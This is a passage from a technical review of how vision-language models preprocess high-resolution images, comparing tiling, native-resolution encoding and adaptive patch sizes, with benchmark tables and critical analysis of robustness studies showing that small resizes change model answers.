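The pyramid changes the input, but the encoder still processes each tile separately. *FALCON* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) changes the encoder so that tiles share information during encoding. It adds 64 learned vectors, called registers, to the 576 patches of each tile. The registers collect information from the patches, and an additional attention step at every layer lets the registers of all tiles exchange it. The language model receives only the registers, a ninefold reduction in tokens.

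The registers also reduce the computation needed to exchange information between tiles. With 16 tiles, attention among all 9,216 patches would take about 85 million comparisons per layer, whereas attention among 1,024 registers takes about one million.

The FALCON experiments compared this method with encoding each tile separately, Mini-Monkey's pyramid, and shifted-window attention, an earlier technique that exchanges information only within local regions. V* tests how well models perceive small details in large images, and MME-RealWorld covers subjects such as satellite pictures and street scenes.

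| Method | V* | MME-RealWorld, perception | MME-RealWorld, reasoning | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tiles | 51.3 | 38.2 | 35.6 | 85.7 |
| Image pyramid | 50.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 86.3 |
| Shifted-window attention | 60.2 | 41.0 | 38.1 | 86.4 |
| Register attention | 61.3 | 42.1 | 39.0 | 87.3 |

Most of the gain on V* appears with either form of exchange, and the registers' wider reach adds only about a point. This suggests that isolating the tiles from each other matters as much as cutting up the image. However, both attention methods add trainable layers and the pyramid does not, so some of the improvement may come from the added capacity. The pyramid helped much less here than in Mini-Monkey's own tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the pyramid encoding the same content repeatedly.

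Ordinary tiling also produces redundant tokens, because the overview duplicates what the tiles show and a tile of empty sky takes as many tokens as a tile of small print. In FALCON, increasing the registers from 64 to 144 per tile brought only small further gains and roughly doubled the training time.

### When tiling lowers accuracy

In *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning* (2025), Jacquin de Margerie, Roger and Rish tested how much the tiles and the overview each contribute. They rebuilt the pipeline of Monkey, a tiling model from 2023, and trained five versions that differed only in how they divided the image. Within each version, every image got the same grid, whatever its shape.

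| Grid | Overview | ScienceQA (images) | GQA | TextVQA | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untiled | – | 71.34 | 54.08 | 52.99 | 28.30 | 58.40 | 78.57 |
| 2 × 2 | no | 73.53 | 50.80 | 39.83 | 23.20 | 28.60 | 81.86 |
| 2 × 2 | yes | 78.19 | 54.20 | 49.96 | 27.10 | 30.60 | 81.53 |
| 3 × 3 | no | 66.09 | 38.54 | 36.25 | 15.60 | 16.70 | 33.01 |
| 3 × 3 | yes | 80.17 | 53.82 | 49.63 | 29.50 | 29.80 | 77.00 |

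The 2 by 2 split scored 73.53% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, compared with 71.34% for the untiled model. Adding an overview raised the score to 78.19%. The overview mattered most for the 3 by 3 split. Without it, accuracy on GQA fell by 15 points and the POPE score fell from 77.00 to 33.01. A ninth of a picture often contains only part of an object, so the model had little basis for deciding what the whole picture showed.

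In the paper's own tests, TextVQA scores fell under every form of tiling, by 3 to almost 17 points, even though the paper concludes that tiling especially helps with fine details such as small text. Scores on LLaVA-Bench, which grades open-ended answers about images, fell by roughly half or more. On these tasks, fragmenting the image evidently hurt more than the sharper input helped.

The model's small encoder limits how far these results apply. Its language model has 7 billion parameters, but its encoder, a small Vision Transformer (ViT-S/16), has about 22 million, compared with 304 million in LLaVA-NeXT's encoder. A weak encoder may fail to read text even in a sharp tile, in which case tiling causes damage at the seams without making the text easier to read. In the MM1.5 tests, which used a stronger encoder and different training, tiling greatly improved scores on text-heavy benchmarks.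 The December 2025 results are therefore better evidence that an overview helps than that tiling generally harms reading.

Larger models show a milder trade-off. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit from 4 to 16 tiles in a 7-billion-parameter MM1.5 model, its average score rose from 64.5 to 68.0 on text-heavy benchmarks but fell from 61.1 to 58.7 on knowledge benchmarks. *NVLM* (2024) likewise reports that tiling greatly improves text reading but sometimes weakens reasoning when a model simply joins the tokens of all tiles end to end.

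### Models that still tile

Tiling remains common among open models. InternVL3 and InternVL3.5, both from 2025, still use the InternVL family's tiling method. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model for documents and video that follows InternVL in matching the tile grid to the image's proportions. It uses 512-pixel tiles, at most 12 per image in training, plus an overview. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), a 40-billion-parameter model for business use, also chooses a grid for each image and slices the image into tiles. Some search tools cut up large images before they call a model, and *CVSearch* (2026) shows that their fixed partitions split objects just as tiling does.

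## Models that accept images at native resolution

Native-resolution models avoid the seams of tiling because they encode the whole image at once. Alibaba's Qwen line moved to this design with Qwen2-VL in 2024 and kept it through Qwen3-VL, according to a history of the series by Zhao and colleagues. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) also lists Qwen3.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 as native-resolution models. All these models still have a pixel limit, and software shrinks any image that exceeds it.

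### Packing images of different sizes

Graphics processors work most efficiently on batches in which every item has the same shape, but images of different sizes produce patch sequences of different lengths. *Native Visual Understanding* (2025) explains that the simple remedy, padding every sequence to the length of the longest, wastes computation. Three images with 256, 576 and 1,024 patches would take up 3,072 slots, of which 1,216 would hold only padding.

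*Patch n' Pack* (Dehghani, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) borrows a better method from language-model training. Its encoder, NaViT, joins the patches of several images into one sequence, so the three images need only 1,856 slots. A mask stops each patch from attending to patches of other images. Of the about 3.4 million comparisons each layer would make without the mask, only the 1.4 million within images count. Packed sequences have a fixed total length, so they still contain a little padding, typically less than 2%.

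Packing also let Dehghani and colleagues mix image sizes during training. With equal computation, models trained on sizes drawn at random from 64 pixels up to some maximum did as well as or better than models trained only at that maximum, even on test images of that size. NaViT matched the best ordinary Vision Transformer with a quarter of the training computation. This gain came mostly from processing more images in the same time and less from keeping their proportions. NaViT classified images and matched them with captions, so its accuracy results may not carry over to multimodal models, but Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Kimi-VL all use its packing method.

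### Positions without a fixed grid

The encoder also needs position embeddings for grids that were not in its training data. If it learns one embedding for each cell, a 64 by 64 grid takes 4,096 embeddings, and the training images must cover every combination of row and column. NaViT instead learns one embedding per row and one per column and adds the two, so 128 embeddings cover the same grid.

Most later models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE). Self-attention compares patches through the dot product of two vectors, a query and a key, and RoPE rotates parts of these vectors by angles that depend on position. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) illustrates the two-dimensional version with a vector of four numbers. RoPE rotates the first pair by an angle xθ, where x is the patch's column, and the second pair by yθ, where y is its row.

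Suppose the column pairs of a query and a key have lengths a and b and start at an angle φ to each other. After rotation, their dot product is

a b cos(φ + (x − x′)θ)

where x and x′ are the two columns. Only the difference x − x′ matters, so patches in columns 3 and 5 compare exactly as they would in columns 103 and 105. Real encoders use many such pairs with different values of θ. The developers of Mistral's *Pixtral 12B* (2024) chose this method because learned embeddings need interpolation at new image sizes, which often lowers accuracy.

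However, rotary position embeddings do not guarantee that an encoder will work well on images larger than those it was trained on. For example, an encoder trained on images at most 64 patches wide has never computed attention between patches 200 columns apart.

Kimi-VL combines learned position embeddings with rotary ones. Its encoder started from SigLIP, an earlier encoder with learned embeddings. The *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that interpolating those embeddings preserves SigLIP's abilities but works less well as resolution rises, so the developers added rotary embeddings. The learned grid has 64 by 64 cells, according to *Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct vision encoder and projector for Kornia*, a repackaged copy of the weights. With 14-pixel patches, an 896 by 896 pixel image fills that grid exactly.

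The language model also needs position information. Pixtral's language model numbers all tokens in a single sequence, with a marker between rows that distinguishes a wide image from a tall one with the same number of patches. *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each visual token separate numbers for time, height and width. This raised the score on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics questions, from 39.2 with single numbering to 43.4. Scores on DocVQA, InfographicVQA and TextVQA changed by half a point or less, so the choice seems to matter little for reading text in ordinary images.

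### Pixel limits and token counts

Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL use 14-pixel patches and merge each two-by-two block into one token, so a token covers 28 by 28 pixels. An image of H by W pixels then gives

N = HW / 28² = HW / 784

visual tokens. Qwen3-VL keeps the merging but has 16-pixel patches, which changes the divisor to 1,024. For an 896 by 896 image, *VTCBench* (2025) gives 1,024 tokens for Qwen2.5-VL and 784 for Qwen3-VL. Pixtral has 16-pixel patches and no merging, so the same image takes 3,136 tokens plus the row markers.

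Before encoding, the software fits the image to three constraints that VeOmni's *Multimodal Data Processing*, a guide to a training framework, lists: a minimum number of pixels, a maximum number and sides that match the patch grid. For Qwen2.5-VL the steps are as follows:

1. Round each side to the nearest multiple of 28.
2. If the result exceeds the maximum P, divide both original sides by √(HW/P) and round down to multiples of 28.
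3. If the result is below the minimum, enlarge both sides in the same way and round up.

The default limits correspond to 4 and 16,384 tokens, according to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team. Qwen suggests a range of 256 to 1,280 tokens to save time and memory. The table shows the effect of both settings on the 4000 by 3000 street photo, its 400 by 300 thumbnail and the 8000 by 6000 drone photo from the earlier sections.

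| Image | Token range | Size after resizing | Visual tokens | Smallest detail of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail | 4–16,384 | 392 × 308 | 154 | letters 3 pixels tall |
| Thumbnail | 256–1,280 | 532 × 392 | 266 | letters 4 pixels tall |
| Street photo | 4–16,384 | 4004 × 2996 | 15,301 | letters 30 pixels tall |
| Street photo | 256–1,280 | 1148 × 840 | 1,230 | letters 8 pixels tall |
| Drone photo | 4–16,384 | 4116 × 3080 | 16,170 | car 10 pixels wide |
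| Drone photo | 256–1,280 | 1148 × 840 | 1,230 | car 3 pixels wide |

The thumbnail takes 154 tokens at the default setting, compared with 3,328 in InternVL 1.5. The street photo keeps its full size, so the sign stays as sharp as the camera recorded it. The drone photo is over the limit, so it shrinks by almost half in each direction. With the lower limit, both large photos end up on the same grid, although the drone photo had four times as many pixels.

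When an H × W image exceeds the limit of P pixels, a detail h pixels tall reaches the encoder at a height of about h√(P/HW) pixels. A camera with twice the resolution in each dimension doubles h, H and W, so this height stays the same and the model gets none of the extra sharpness.

Users have good reason to lower the limit, because large images take a lot of computation. Window attention reduces the computation in Qwen2.5-VL's encoder by restricting most comparisons to nearby patches, but the language model still receives 15,301 tokens for the street photo. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a model that uses the Qwen2.5-VL encoder design. Its encoder can handle images larger than its training resolution, but the developers use that resolution by default to save tokens.

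Some other native-resolution models have lower limits. Pixtral's encoder holds 4,096 patches, enough for a 1024 by 1024 image. The street photo has to shrink at least 3.4-fold to fit, which leaves the letters less than 9 pixels tall. The project page *Kimi VL* gives a limit of 3.2 million pixels for the model's June 2025 version, four times that of the first release, which would raise the letters from about 8 pixels tall to 16. The encoder of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 accepts up to about 3584 by 3584 pixels, the same number as Qwen2.5-VL's default maximum, according to AI4Industry's *MoonViT-V2*, a third-party model card.

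### More pixels are not always better

Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B with every image resized to produce the same number of tokens, and then with token counts that depended on each image's original size.

| Tokens per image | InfographicVQA | OCRBench | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.85 | 572 | 53.33 |
| 576 | 65.72 | 828 | 52.78 |
| 1,600 | 74.99 | 824 | 52.89 |
| 3,136 | 77.27 | 786 | 53.44 |
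| Native, 1,924 on average | 75.89 | 866 | 53.44 |

They conclude that image size has only a small effect on performance and that the model is therefore robust. This fits the MMMU results, which depend mostly on knowledge and reasoning, but the InfographicVQA score at 64 tokens is less than half the score at 576. The OCRBench score fell when the token count rose from 576 to 3,136, although a larger token count cannot remove detail.

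Wang and colleagues found that raising the minimum pixel setting helped at first and then caused a severe drop on OCRBench, which contains many very small images. They suggest that greatly enlarged small images look unlike anything in the training data. If so, native-resolution models can fail on an image simply because its size differs from those in the training data, even when preprocessing has removed no detail.

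### Enlarging and padding the same image

Schild and de Melo studied this kind of failure by changing an image's size without changing its content. They took 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. MME and MMStar cover general perception and reasoning, MM-Vet requires open-ended answers, CharXiv covers scientific charts, and MathVerse covers mathematical diagrams. They tested ten models, which they group into five families, including LLaVA-1.5, Llama 3.2, Pixtral and three generations of Qwen.

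One test enlarged each image by 1.5 to 6 times with a bicubic filter, so every object kept its share of the picture but was spread over more patches. The other test placed the unchanged image on a larger white canvas, either in the centre or at the top left. Two-dimensional padding extended the canvas in both directions, while one-dimensional padding extended it in only one and so changed its proportions.

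The paper uses two scores to separate sensitivity to size from general ability. The Area Under the Scaling Curve (AUSC) measures how well a model retains correct answers. It uses only the questions that the model answered correctly on the original images. If A_j is the accuracy on those questions at size level j, and there are M levels, then

AUSC = 1/(M − 1) × Σ (A_j + A_{j+1})/2, summed over j from 1 to M − 1.

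For example, accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 at three sizes give (0.85 + 0.75)/2 = 0.80. A score of 1 means the model kept every correct answer.

The Prediction Variance Score (PVS) is the share of a model's wrong answers on the original images that become correct after a given change. The padding results below are for centred images.

| Model | Original accuracy | AUSC, one-dimensional padding | AUSC, two-dimensional padding | AUSC, enlargement | PVS, enlargement |
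|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.352 | 0.723 | 0.673 | 0.751 | 0.306 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.499 | 0.569 | 0.719 | 0.777 | 0.475 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.499 | 0.521 | 0.707 | 0.890 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.448 | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.827 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.562 | 0.786 | 0.850 | 0.851 | 0.334 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.536 | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.846 | 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.604 | 0.858 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.349 |
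| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.466 | 0.803 | 0.827 | 0.836 | 0.445 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.600 | 0.836 | 0.855 | 0.775 | 0.429 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.627 | 0.842 | 0.866 | 0.683 | 0.398 |

Pixtral kept the largest share of its correct answers under enlargement (0.890) but the smallest under one-dimensional padding (0.521). Qwen3-VL-8B did well under padding but scored only 0.683 under enlargement. A single robustness score would hide this difference.

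Pixtral's stability may be partly due to its pixel limit. An 800 by 600 image enlarged by 1.5 needs more than 4,096 patches, so the software shrinks it, and any larger version, to nearly the same size before it reaches the encoder. In Qwen3-VL, the same image grows from 475 tokens to 7,500 when enlarged fourfold, so the two models were not tested under the same conditions.

Within the Qwen3-VL family, AUSC under enlargement falls as model size increases, from 0.836 for the 2B model to 0.775 for the 4B and 0.683 for the 8B. Preprocessing can't easily explain this drop, because all three models count tokens in the same way. Schild and de Melo suggest that the 8B model may have overfitted to a narrow range of detail per patch, but they did not test this.

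### Diluted attention or unusual proportions

Padding could harm a model by diluting its attention. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so every blank token takes a small share. Suppose 10 relevant tokens each have an attention score 3 units higher than a blank token's, and so get e³, or about 20, times the weight. Together they receive 69% of the attention when there are 90 blank tokens, but only 18% when there are 890. Schild and de Melo found this pattern in attention maps from Qwen2-VL-2B, in cases where a correct answer became wrong after the image changed.

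One-dimensional padding lowered accuracy by 5 to 18%, compared with at most 10% for two-dimensional padding. If dilution were the main cause, two-dimensional padding should do more harm, because it adds more tokens. Tripling a canvas's width triples the token count, and tripling its height as well increases the count ninefold. Schild and de Melo conclude that extreme proportions push the position encodings outside the range the model learned, and that this matters more than dilution.

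The gap between the two kinds of padding varies widely across models, although the paper calls it consistent and substantial. The gap is large for Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2-VL, at most about 2 points for the newer Qwen models, and reversed for LLaVA-1.5. Schild and de Melo suggest that training on more varied proportions might explain the improvement in Qwen.

The test is better evidence against dilution as the main cause than it is for position encodings as the cause. Before any shrinking, every row and column number in a canvas of triple width also appears in a canvas of triple width and height, so the unfamiliar part must be the overall shape or a combination of row and column ranges. Llama 3.2 splits images into tiles, so a long canvas can also change the tile grid. Changing the position encoding while keeping the canvas the same would separate these causes.

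White space itself does little harm. In another check, Schild and de Melo whited out everything in high-resolution photos that was irrelevant to the question, and every model's performance improved. For the same number of tokens, blank areas evidently hurt performance less than real but irrelevant content.

The models also did worse on images at the top left of the canvas than on centred ones, which suggests that they had learned to rely on the subject being in the middle.

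### How many errors come from the input

Across all models and changes, PVS ranged from 0.29 to 0.49. Schild and de Melo infer that many errors come from how the model receives the image and only a small fraction from a basic inability to reason. Their main example is Llama 3.2, which at first answered about half the questions wrongly. Only 11.4% of all questions stayed wrong under every change, while 38.7% became right under at least one.

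Some of these rescues must be due to chance. MME uses yes-or-no questions, so whenever a model changes a wrong answer, the new one is right. MMStar has four options per question. A model that guessed at random each time would correct half of its errors on MME and a quarter on MMStar. The paper does not correct PVS for guessing or report a baseline in which the models answer the same questions again with unchanged images.

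The problem gets worse when an error counts as rescued if any one of many attempts succeeds. Five independent guesses among four options include at least one correct answer 76% of the time. Llama 3.2 corrected 77% of its errors at least once across five kinds of change, each tried at several sizes. The two figures match partly by coincidence, because repeated answers are not independent and chance helps little with open-ended questions. Still, a high rescue rate alone is not enough to show that a model has hidden ability.

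Another measure in the same paper gives much lower rescue rates. On average, 6.0 to 8.5% of all questions changed from wrong to right, depending on the model. Dividing this by each model's initial error rate shows that a change rescued 9 to 20% of errors, whereas the average PVS is 33 to 48%. As defined, the two figures should agree if they cover the same changes. The corresponding figures for lost answers do agree closely with AUSC, so the discrepancy probably comes from how rescues were counted. For instance, a question may count as rescued if any one size corrects it.

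Comparing gains with losses removes part of the effect of chance, because random changes around a stable accuracy would balance out. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 8.6% of answers changed from right to wrong and 6.7% from wrong to right, a net loss of about 2 points. For Llama 3.2, the figures were 17.3% and 8.3%, a net loss of 9 points. Changing the size or canvas therefore lowers the accuracy of some models even though the image content stays the same, but the claim that most errors come from the input remains unproven.

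The type of question also affects stability. Many of the Qwen models kept more correct answers on MME, MMStar and MM-Vet than on CharXiv and MathVerse. Questions about charts and diagrams often depend on one small region, which may explain the difference, but none of the benchmarks includes the size of that region.

### Changing the patch size

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch Doesn't Fit All*, blame the fixed patch size for much of this instability. They resized benchmark images to pixel ranges from 112 by 112 to 3584 by 3584 and tested Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL, Ovis2.5 and SAIL-VL. Each model did best in a different range and was less accurate at the smallest and largest sizes. When they converted Qwen2.5-VL to patch sizes from 7 to 42 pixels, smaller patches worked better for small images and larger patches for large ones.

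Their method, AdaPatch, chooses a patch size s for each image:

s = 14 × (r/896)^0.5 × (0.2/ρ)^0.3

Here r measures resolution, for example by the length of the shorter side, and ρ measures how densely the image is packed with information. To estimate ρ, the method compares the encoder's early features for the image with those for a half-size copy. The more the features differ, the more detail shrinking would destroy, and the higher ρ is. At ρ = 0.2, a 3584-pixel square image gets 28-pixel patches and needs 16,384 of them instead of 65,536. A dense document of the same size with ρ = 0.4 gets patches of about 23 pixels. A 224-pixel square image with ρ = 0.2 gets 7-pixel patches.

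The encoder's first layer is built for 14-pixel patches, so AdaPatch converts that layer's weights to each new patch size without further training. If the matrix B resizes a 14-pixel patch to the new size, the original weights w become w′ = (Bᵀ)⁺w, where the plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix is not square.

The method improved 58 of 64 results, from four models on 16 benchmarks. The largest gains were on OCRBench, whose images vary greatly in size:

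| Model | OCRBench, fixed patches | OCRBench, AdaPatch | DocVQA, fixed patches | DocVQA, AdaPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 821 | 845 | 92.31 | 92.62 |
| SAIL-VL-2B | 783 | 855 | 91.48 | 92.89 |
| Ovis2.5-2B | 706 | 814 | 93.90 | 93.22 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 865 | 890 | 96.45 | 98.33 |

Some results got worse. Ovis2.5-2B lost 0.7 points on DocVQA, and Kimi-VL fell from 70.0 to 68.7 on LLaVA-Bench. AdaPatch also slows down the processing of small images, because they need more patches, but speeds it up considerably for large ones.

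The conversion formula casts doubt on the diagnosis that the patches were the wrong size. For any patch z of the new size, w′·z equals w·(B⁺z), where B⁺z is the patch resized back to 14 pixels. In the version without training, using a 28-pixel patch therefore has the same effect as shrinking that part of the image by half, and using a 7-pixel patch has the same effect as enlarging it, except that the resizing happens in the encoder's first layer instead of in preprocessing. The method also returns the number of patches to a more familiar range, so the gains could come from correcting either the patch size or the patch count.

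Liu and colleagues compared AdaPatch with ordinary resizing, but they resized all images to the same range, between 896 and 1344 pixels. On SAIL-VL-2B, this resizing alone raised the OCRBench score from 783 to 822, more than half of AdaPatch's gain, but lowered the DocVQA score from 91.48 to 90.24. A fairer control would resize each image by the factor that AdaPatch chose for it. If that matched AdaPatch's scores, users could get most of the benefit by setting pixel limits separately for each image.

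Training with several patch sizes avoids this equivalence, since the model can learn separate weights for each size. SAIL-VL-2B scored 535 on OCRBench after further training with AdaPatch, compared with 418 after the same training with fixed patches. Both scores were far below the original model's 783, because the smaller training set had damaged its reading ability.

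## One-pixel resizes that change the answer

Preprocessing maps the many possible image sizes onto a limited set of visual configurations, each a combination of internal image size, tile arrangement and token grid. Most one-pixel changes to an image's size leave its configuration the same, but at certain sizes one extra pixel changes it, and the model receives almost the same picture in a different form.

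### Where the thresholds lie

Qwen2.5-VL rounds each side to the nearest multiple of 28 pixels, so its rounding thresholds lie halfway between multiples. An image 896 pixels wide and 657 high becomes 896 by 644 and gives 32 × 23 = 736 tokens. At a height of 658, it becomes 896 by 672 and gives 768. That is only 4% more tokens, but resizing squeezes the first image vertically by 2% and stretches the second by 2%, so details near the bottom edge move by almost a whole token. Qwen3-VL uses multiples of 32, as *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) describes.

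Tiling models have fewer thresholds and larger jumps. InternVL's tile count stayed the same for 70.2% of questions when Zhao and colleagues raised the size setting from 224 to 2048 pixels. But adding one pixel to the height alone slightly changes the image's aspect ratio, which is enough to switch the tile grid if the image is close to a threshold.

MiniCPM-V, a family of small models designed to run on phones, uses the partition rule from *LLaVA-UHD*. As Yao, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain in *MiniCPM-V*, the software first estimates how many tiles an image of width W and height H needs. With 448-pixel tiles, this is

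N = WH/448², rounded up.

It then considers every grid of N − 1, N or N + 1 tiles and picks the one with m columns and n rows that minimises

|log(W/H) − log(m/n)|.

For an image of 905 by 640 pixels, N is 3, so the software considers grids of two, three and four tiles. The best candidates are 2 by 2, with a ratio of 1, and 2 by 1, with a ratio of 2. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between these ratios is √2, or about 1.4142. The image's ratio is just below that, at 1.4141, so it gets four tiles. At a height of 639 pixels, the ratio rises to 1.4163 and the image gets two tiles.

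The software then resizes each tile to about the area of a 448-pixel square, which scales the four small tiles by 1.18 and the two large ones by 0.83. Letters 20 pixels tall reach the encoder at about 24 pixels in the small tiles and 17 in the large ones. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model keeps this partition rule and uses 64 tokens per tile. Losing one row of pixels therefore cuts the total, including the overview, from 320 tokens to 192.

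### Crossing a threshold

*Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows such a switch in a photo from TextVQA. When the photo's height changed by one pixel, MiniCPM-V-4.5 split it into two tiles instead of four, and its answer changed from 24 to 1. The number printed below the name "LOPEZ" in the photo is 24.

To find out how common this is, they tested seven models on TextVQA, DocVQA, ChartQA (questions about charts) and VQAv2 (questions about everyday photos). They resized each source image to make two pairs, with the images in each pair differing by one pixel in height or width. In one pair that pixel crossed a threshold, while in the control pair, at a nearby size, it left the configuration unchanged. They asked the same question about all four images, and the models always chose their most probable next token, so random sampling could not cause a difference.

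The correctness-flip rate (CFR) is the share of pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. If s_i⁽¹⁾ and s_i⁽²⁾ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then for N pairs

CFR = (1/N) Σ |s_i⁽¹⁾ − s_i⁽²⁾|.

The excess is the CFR of the crossing pairs minus that of the control pairs. The table gives it in percentage points.

| Model | Pairs per benchmark | VQAv2 | TextVQA | DocVQA | ChartQA | Mean |
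|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 512 | 1.37 | 4.69 | 6.25 | 2.73 | 3.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 256 | 5.47 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 7.42 | 5.18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 256 | 3.52 | 7.03 | 7.03 | 3.52 | 5.27 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 512 | 3.12 | 4.30 | 7.81 | 4.30 | 4.88 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 512 | 3.91 | 6.84 | 6.25 | 5.08 | 5.52 |
| InternVL3-8B | 22–95 | 5.26 | 10.87 | 16.67 | 9.09 | 10.47 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 22–95 | 4.21 | 8.70 | 3.33 | 0.00 | 4.06 |

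The excess averages 5.59 points. It is positive in 27 of the 28 combinations, and in 19 of them the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The InternVL figures are the least certain. The largest excess, InternVL3's 16.67 points on DocVQA, amounts to five pairs out of 30. Without the two InternVL models, the average is still 4.9 points. Lin and colleagues report the excess but not the two rates behind it, so the relative increase in flips is unknown.

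A random one-pixel change seldom crosses a threshold; in Qwen2.5-VL, about one in 28 does. But changing a side by more than 28 pixels always crosses at least one threshold if the image stays within the pixel limits, so most ordinary resizing changes the configuration.

### Separating the pixels from the configuration

The two images in a crossing pair differ in both pixels and configuration. To separate these effects, Lin and colleagues processed each image under both configurations, which they call Low and High according to the number of tokens or tiles. This let them change either the image or the configuration while keeping the other fixed. They tested one model from each of four families. In all four models, changing the configuration flipped more answers than changing the image, by 3.56 to 7.93 points.

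This is good evidence that the switch itself causes much of the instability. It does not show which part of the configuration is responsible, because internal size, tile seams and token count all change together.

Using the same configuration for both images made the answers more consistent. The table shows changes from normal processing, in percentage points except for tokens.

| Model | Flips, both Low | Flips, both High | Accuracy, both Low | Accuracy, both High | Tokens, Low / High |
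|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −3.32 | −4.05 | −0.34 | −0.02 | −3.4% / +3.4% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | −4.83 | −7.03 | −2.66 | +3.03 | −37.6% / +37.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | −6.49 | −6.74 | −2.37 | +2.00 | −24.0% / +24.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | −9.03 | −7.38 | −0.43 | +0.70 | −44.2% / +44.2% |

MiniCPM-V-4.5 is 5.7 points more accurate under High than under Low, so some of its flips probably occur because the smaller configuration loses detail. Lost detail cannot explain much of Qwen3-VL-8B's instability. Its two configurations use similar numbers of tokens and are almost equally accurate overall, yet they get different questions wrong.

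### Errors on text the model can still read

Lin and colleagues then examined 300 errors that disappeared when they changed the configuration but kept the same image. They gave the model the same visual tokens that had led to the wrong answer and asked it to read the relevant content, describing the field or its location where necessary but never supplying the answer. In 178 cases (59.3%), the model transcribed the needed text completely.

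In these cases the information survived preprocessing and encoding, since the model could read the text when told where to look. Because the guidance removed the need to search, the result does not show whether the model had failed to find the text or had found it and not used it. In the other 122 cases the model did not produce a complete transcription, so lost detail remains a possible cause.

Lin and colleagues ran a further test on LLaVA-NeXT, whose visual tokens correspond to known regions of the image. They blocked the text tokens' attention to the region containing the answer in every layer of the language model. As a control, they blocked attention to an equal number of tokens elsewhere in the same view and subtracted that effect. The table shows how often blocking changed the answer or spoiled the transcription.

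| Configuration | Original question | Guided reading |
|---|---|---|
| The one that gave a correct answer | 82.1% | 71.8% |
| The one that gave a wrong answer | 38.5% | 74.4% |

Guided reading depended on the region about equally in both configurations, but answers to the original question depended on it much less in the configuration that caused the error. A second measure, the drop in the probability of the model's original output, showed the same pattern. For the key words of the output, the gap between configurations was 1.6 natural-log units larger in answering than in reading, a factor of about five in probability.

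Lin and colleagues suggest that a configuration change can make a model use information less, even when that information stays readable. However, the low figure of 38.5% is partly expected, because a wrong answer such as 1 is unlikely to depend on the place where 24 is printed. The test confirms that the model was not relying on the right region, but provides less evidence about why.

They also tried to correct the 178 readable errors with increasing amounts of help:

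| Help added at each step | Errors corrected so far |
|---|---|
| Ask the model to check its answer | 33 (18.5%) |
| Point to the annotated field or location | 65 (36.5%) |
| Have the model transcribe or describe the image first | 147 (82.6%) |
| Use annotations to select the best of its transcriptions | 173 (97.2%) |

In the final figure, an error counts as corrected if any of several prompts worked, and the last step used reference values to choose among the model's own transcriptions. The figure is therefore not the success rate of an automatic repair. The 173 corrected cases are 57.7% of all 300 errors. Every test began with a known error, so the results also cannot show how many correct answers the same prompts would make wrong. Lin and colleagues describe reliable automatic recovery as unresolved.

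### Small shifts and mild rescaling

Answers can also change when the configuration stays the same. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) applied 27 small changes to each test image. Some were cyclic shifts, which move the picture sideways by up to 16 pixels and wrap whatever leaves one side around to the other. These shifts preserve the image size and therefore the configuration. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered that a picture showed two monarch butterflies, then answered that it did not after a shift of two pixels. The probability of its answer changed by a wide margin, so this was not a near tie.

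The table shows how often answers changed on NaturalBench, a set of simple but tricky questions about photos. The first number is the share of altered images that got a new answer. The second is the share of original images for which at least one alteration of that type changed the answer.

| Model | Shift | Padding or cropping | Rescaling to 0.9 | Rescaling to 0.9, padded to original size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
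| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% / 17% | 7% / 17% | 8% / 8% | 8% / 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% / 24% | 8% / 21% | 9% / 9% | 9% / 12% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% / 11% | 4% / 11% | 2% / 2% | 5% / 6% |
| InternVL | 5% / 14% | 5% / 14% | 2% / 2% | 6% / 8% |
| GPT-4o | 8% / 19% | 8% / 18% | 8% / 8% | 8% / 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% / 17% | 7% / 17% | 6% / 6% | 8% / 10% |

Rescaling shows the influence of preprocessing most clearly. Rosenfeld and colleagues shrank images uniformly to 0.9 scale. LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to a fixed size and InternVL fits it to a grid based on its shape, which largely undoes the shrinking before the encoder runs, and only 2% of their answers changed. Qwen2.5-VL converts the smaller image into a different token grid, and 8 to 9% of its answers changed. When the researchers padded the smaller images back to their original size, the preprocessing in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL could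 no longer undo the shrinking, and their rates of changed answers rose to 5% and 6%.

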